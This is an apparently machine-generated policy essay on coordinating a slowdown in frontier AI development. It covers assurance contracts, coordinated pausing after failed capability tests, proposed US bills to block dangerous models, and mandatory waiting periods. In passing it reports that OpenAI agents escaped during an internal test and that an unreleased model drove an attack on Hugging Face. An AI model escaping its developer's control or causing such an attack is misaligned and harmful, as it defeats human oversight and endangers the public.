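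Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also began without penalties, and adding outside certifiers later made no clear difference to pollution or accidents. But the accord's signatories concede that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

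Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that no incident prompted the delay and describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments. Under another of these measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models, although it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

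In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

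Trump has urged unrestricted development so that the United States can outpace China. At the signing of the accord, he said the race would have a winner and a loser, with probably no second place. His administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Reporting incidents is a much smaller commitment than slowing down together.

### Willing to slow down, but not alone

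If Amodei and Altman mean what they say, their companies have an assurance problem. Each is willing to slow down but does not, because it fears that others will keep going.

Suppose that five frontier developers would each gain 5 if they all slowed down, because they would have time to make their models safer without losing customers to one another. A developer that slows down while any rival keeps going loses 6. If nobody slows down, nobody gains or loses. A developer should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will slow down is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 86 per cent sure that each one will slow down.

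A company that slows down alone may give up much of its lead without gaining the world much time, as Anthropic's delay illustrates. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the delay may do little to slow the field, because Anthropic's rivals are still working. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

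A public statement can help by creating common knowledge that companies want a slowdown. Even if every company privately wants one, a company that doubts its rivals' intentions will keep racing, and its rivals will expect this and race too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing the July statement.

A free rider could sign the same statement. A developer that would gain 8 by racing while the other four slowed down would want everyone else to believe in a slowdown. Actions that put a developer at a disadvantage are better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that doing so really hurt its competitive position. But outsiders can't easily verify such claims. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The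 author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### A contract that binds only if everyone signs

Schmidtz, the philosopher who defends honest holdouts, has a remedy for cases like this that does not rely on state coercion, called an assurance contract. Each party promises to contribute, but the promise is enforceable only if all the others contribute too. Klosko compares this to a money-back guarantee. Schmidtz was writing about citizens and public goods in general, but the idea is easy to apply to the five developers.

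A developer that signs gains 5 if the other four sign. If any of them refuses, the contract binds nobody. Signing therefore never risks the loss of 6, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how likely its rivals are to sign.

The contract also deals with the free rider that hoped to gain 8. If it refuses to sign, the others are free to race and it gets nothing, so its best choice is to sign and take the 5. It might still cheat by training a model in secret, which is why Amodei regards evaluators inside each company as the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

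Anthropic tried something similar in June, when it pledged to slow down on the condition that every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", predicting that at least one rival would always refuse. Any contract that needs unanimous consent has the same weak point, because a single refusal can block it.

### When one firm gains nothing

Suppose the fifth developer thinks the danger is imaginary. It sees no benefit in slowing down and would lose 2 in delayed sales even if everyone waited. It refuses to sign, so the contract lapses and the four willing developers miss out on the 20 they would have gained together. Schmidtz concedes that unanimity is not feasible once there are honest holdouts.

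The four could pay the fifth to sign. A payment of 2 would cover its loss, but it could demand almost 20, because without its signature they get nothing. Klosko objects that a unanimity rule gives this leverage to anyone who refuses. Klosko also worries about pretended holdouts, who make the problem worse. Suppose two willing developers pretend to see no benefit and demand 12 each. The other three together gain only 15 from a slowdown, so they can't pay 24, and the contract fails even though every developer wanted it.

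An easier contract might take effect once four of the five developers had signed. This would work if the fifth were years behind. But if it were at the frontier, the other four would each lose 6, so they would not sign. Whenever four signatures are enough, every developer would rather be the one that doesn't sign. Klosko makes the same point about public goods that need general but not universal support.

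He also objects that in a large society nobody would know whether one person had contributed. This objection matters less here because everyone would notice if one of five leading AI companies refused to sign, although cheating by a company that had signed would be harder to detect.

If the state compels all five developers to slow down, the four willing ones gain a total of 20 and the fifth loses 2, for a net gain of 18. The question is again what entitles the state to impose that loss. Even if all five agreed to slow down, they might need the state's help, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination will require government support.

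### Pausing when a model fails a test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of a scheme that does not require anyone to slow down until there is evidence of danger. Each frontier developer has its models tested for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers are told, and they pause work on similar models and stop publishing related research. The failed model's developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

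| Version | What makes developers pause | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | One developer that stays out might cause severe harm |
| Agreement between developers | A contract with penalties | A developer could pay the penalty and carry on |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
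| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Harder to bring about than a private agreement |

They especially like the shared auditor, which they think would provide much of the benefit of a law and be easier to achieve. They add that having the auditor notify the other developers might also reduce the antitrust problem, but leave the legal analysis to specialists.

An honest holdout has less reason to refuse this scheme than Schmidtz's contract. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units from a pause. If it thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that any model will fail the tests, it expects to lose 0.2 units by joining. A developer that refuses may therefore be less confident than it claims, or it may distrust the tests. If it expects them to fail a harmless model 40 per cent of the time, it expects to lose 4 units.

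The scheme can also halt careful developers' work because of someone else's failure, since one dangerous model stops work at every company with a similar one. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers used different auditors, a company that was falling behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. They leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail, which is another instance of the specification problem. They think the threshold should be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that it misses a real danger.

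### Who could block a model

The main proposals in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model without waiting for developers to agree. None was law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of them, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress before Politico published it in October.

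| Proposal | When the government could block a model | Who decides | When a court normally hears the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When it finds a model dangerous | The government | After the decision |
| MONITOR Act | Until it approves the release of an advanced model | The government | After the decision |
| SAFE AI Act | When it finds a model dangerous | The government | After the decision |
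| Anthropic's draft | When there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | Before the decision |

The last column follows the general American rule that a company can challenge an agency's final decision in court. The decision usually stands in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Anthropic's draft instead makes the Commerce Department prove its case first, and the risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

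This order determines who bears the risk while the two sides argue. If the dispute takes 30 days, a developer with a harmless model loses a month of sales under the MONITOR Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the public could be exposed to a dangerous model for that month, unless the court issued an emergency order. If the developer had published the weights by then, the government could not recall them even if it later won the case.

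The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might find it hard to predict which ones would be blocked. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go beyond blocking models by putting government evaluators inside companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

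### Too weak or too powerful

Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it much harder to block a model than under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

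Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends the role of the courts in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He says the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against abuse, but the standard should not be so high that officials can never use the power. He adds that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. This matters because an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

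Mowshowitz answers that some AI disasters may be irreversible, so the government should block the model first and argue afterwards. He points out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the draft's thresholds, because it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. A threshold based on harm is a poor measure of how dangerous a model could become.

Others worry more about the people who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning the race. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture adds to this suspicion. Some lawmakers think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar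 and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A law could answer both Mowshowitz and Cimino by letting officials block a model immediately for a short period, perhaps 14 days. The block would then end unless a court extended it. Mowshowitz notes that American workplace safety law already lets a court issue an emergency order without first notifying the employer. He also says that the government has in practice already blocked one Anthropic model, Fable 5, and that the improvised way it did so harmed relations with allies. A formal procedure might therefore protect developers better than none.

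Amodei's November essay goes further than his company's draft. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and he wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. He does not think self-regulation is enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

### Is release approval justified?

Requiring approval before release would serve a basic need if officials used it to prevent biological weapons attacks, large cyberattacks, or a loss of control over AI, but not if they refused a licence because a model might embarrass the industry or compete with a favoured company.

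The power to block releases also lets the state overrule a developer's decision to release a model, which disclosure laws cannot do. A published framework or an incident report may reveal a danger, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1 shows that developers sometimes make that decision responsibly, but some may not, especially if they sincerely think the tests exaggerate the danger.

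Requiring approval before release is harder to defend. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped during an internal test, so a legislature that requires such approval should also let officials restrict dangerous internal use. Requiring approval for every advanced model would also delay many harmless ones. A less intrusive rule would let developers release a model after a fixed period unless testers had found a specified dangerous ability.

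Delaying a release can cost a developer a lot of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Standard. If a new model increased that by 5 per cent, a month's delay would cost about $270 million, 27 times as much as the $10 million audit in the earlier example. It is fair for a developer to bear that cost while evaluators resolve a serious doubt about its model, but much less fair if the model is waiting only because the regulator has too few staff. The state should therefore pay for enough testers and accept a deadline.

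### Is a wait of 60 to 90 days justified?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, a developer could sell a much more capable new model and use it for safety research, but could not use it to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the period. The wait would give people time to study a model before it influenced its successors.

The developer's other research would continue with the older model. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, work that takes 90 days with the older model would take 75 with the new one, so a 90-day wait would delay research by 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI contributes most to its own improvement.

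The basic need here is physical security, but the argument depends on a prediction. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may soon be able to. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he sees no real cause for concern, and that AI's growing share of the coding shows only that it is a helpful tool. If he is right, the 90-day wait has little benefit, but it also does little harm, because the tool being delayed barely speeds up research.

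Existing measures do not fill this gap. Release approval would not cover a company's internal use of its own model, and a company that waits voluntarily falls behind those that don't. A mandate is therefore easier to defend here than for most measures, as long as it covers every developer close to the frontier.

The length of the wait is harder to justify. Anthropic has tried only a 14-day wait on itself, so Congress would be asking everyone to wait four to six times as long. Evaluators may need 60 days to study one model and 10 to study a nearly identical one. Legislators could start with a shorter period and let the agency extend it when evaluators name something they still have to check. Officials would also have to distinguish safety work from capability work, which is often difficult.

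Every covered developer would wait the same number of days for each model, but the delay would hurt some more than others. A company that trains a new model every three months would spend much of the year waiting, while one that trains a model every year would hardly notice. This is defensible because the faster company also creates more of the danger. The rule should exempt small developers far behind the leaders, because their refusal to wait would not push anyone else to speed up.

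### When delay costs lives or a lead

Some dissenters accept that AI is dangerous but still think slowing down would do more harm. They are honest holdouts who expect the public good itself, in this case the slowdown, to be harmful, so neither an assurance contract nor a fairer division of the burden would satisfy them.

One such argument is that waiting periods delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI will eventually cure a disease that kills 1 million people a year, a waiting period that delays the cure by 15 days will lead to about 41,000 more deaths. If the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill 100 million people, the wait must lower the probability of that catastrophe by at least 0.04 percentage points to save more lives than the delay loses. Nobody can measure such a small change, and a dissenter who thinks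 the wait would lower the probability by less is not being selfish or irrational.

This objection is stronger against blocking a release than against the waiting period. A blocked model can't help anyone, while doctors could use a new model throughout the 60 to 90 days. A cure also has to go through clinical trials, so saving 15 days in a laboratory may not get it to patients any sooner. But the dissenter can fairly reply that delays add up, and that officials may give too little weight to the people who die waiting because they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack.

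The other argument is that a rival state will not wait. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers lost 45 days twice a year and Chinese developers lost none, a six-month lead would disappear in about two years. The United States would then have made its own companies more careful without controlling the most powerful models, which should worry people more if they believe AI is more dangerous.

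Amodei accepts much of this. He opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine the waiting period with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Neither can show how quickly Chinese developers would catch up, and a dissenter may think export controls will fail.

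A developer is poorly placed to judge whether it should slow down, because it profits from believing that it must not and lacks the intelligence the government has about foreign laboratories. On Klosko's view, citizens should settle such disputes democratically, and a company that loses the vote should comply. For now this favours developers that object to slowing down, because the elected president wants to go faster and Congress has not passed a law to slow anyone down.

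If Congress were to mandate a waiting period, the law could let the government shorten it when a rival state was close to overtaking the United States. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate that state's progress, so the government should base the decision on its own assessment.
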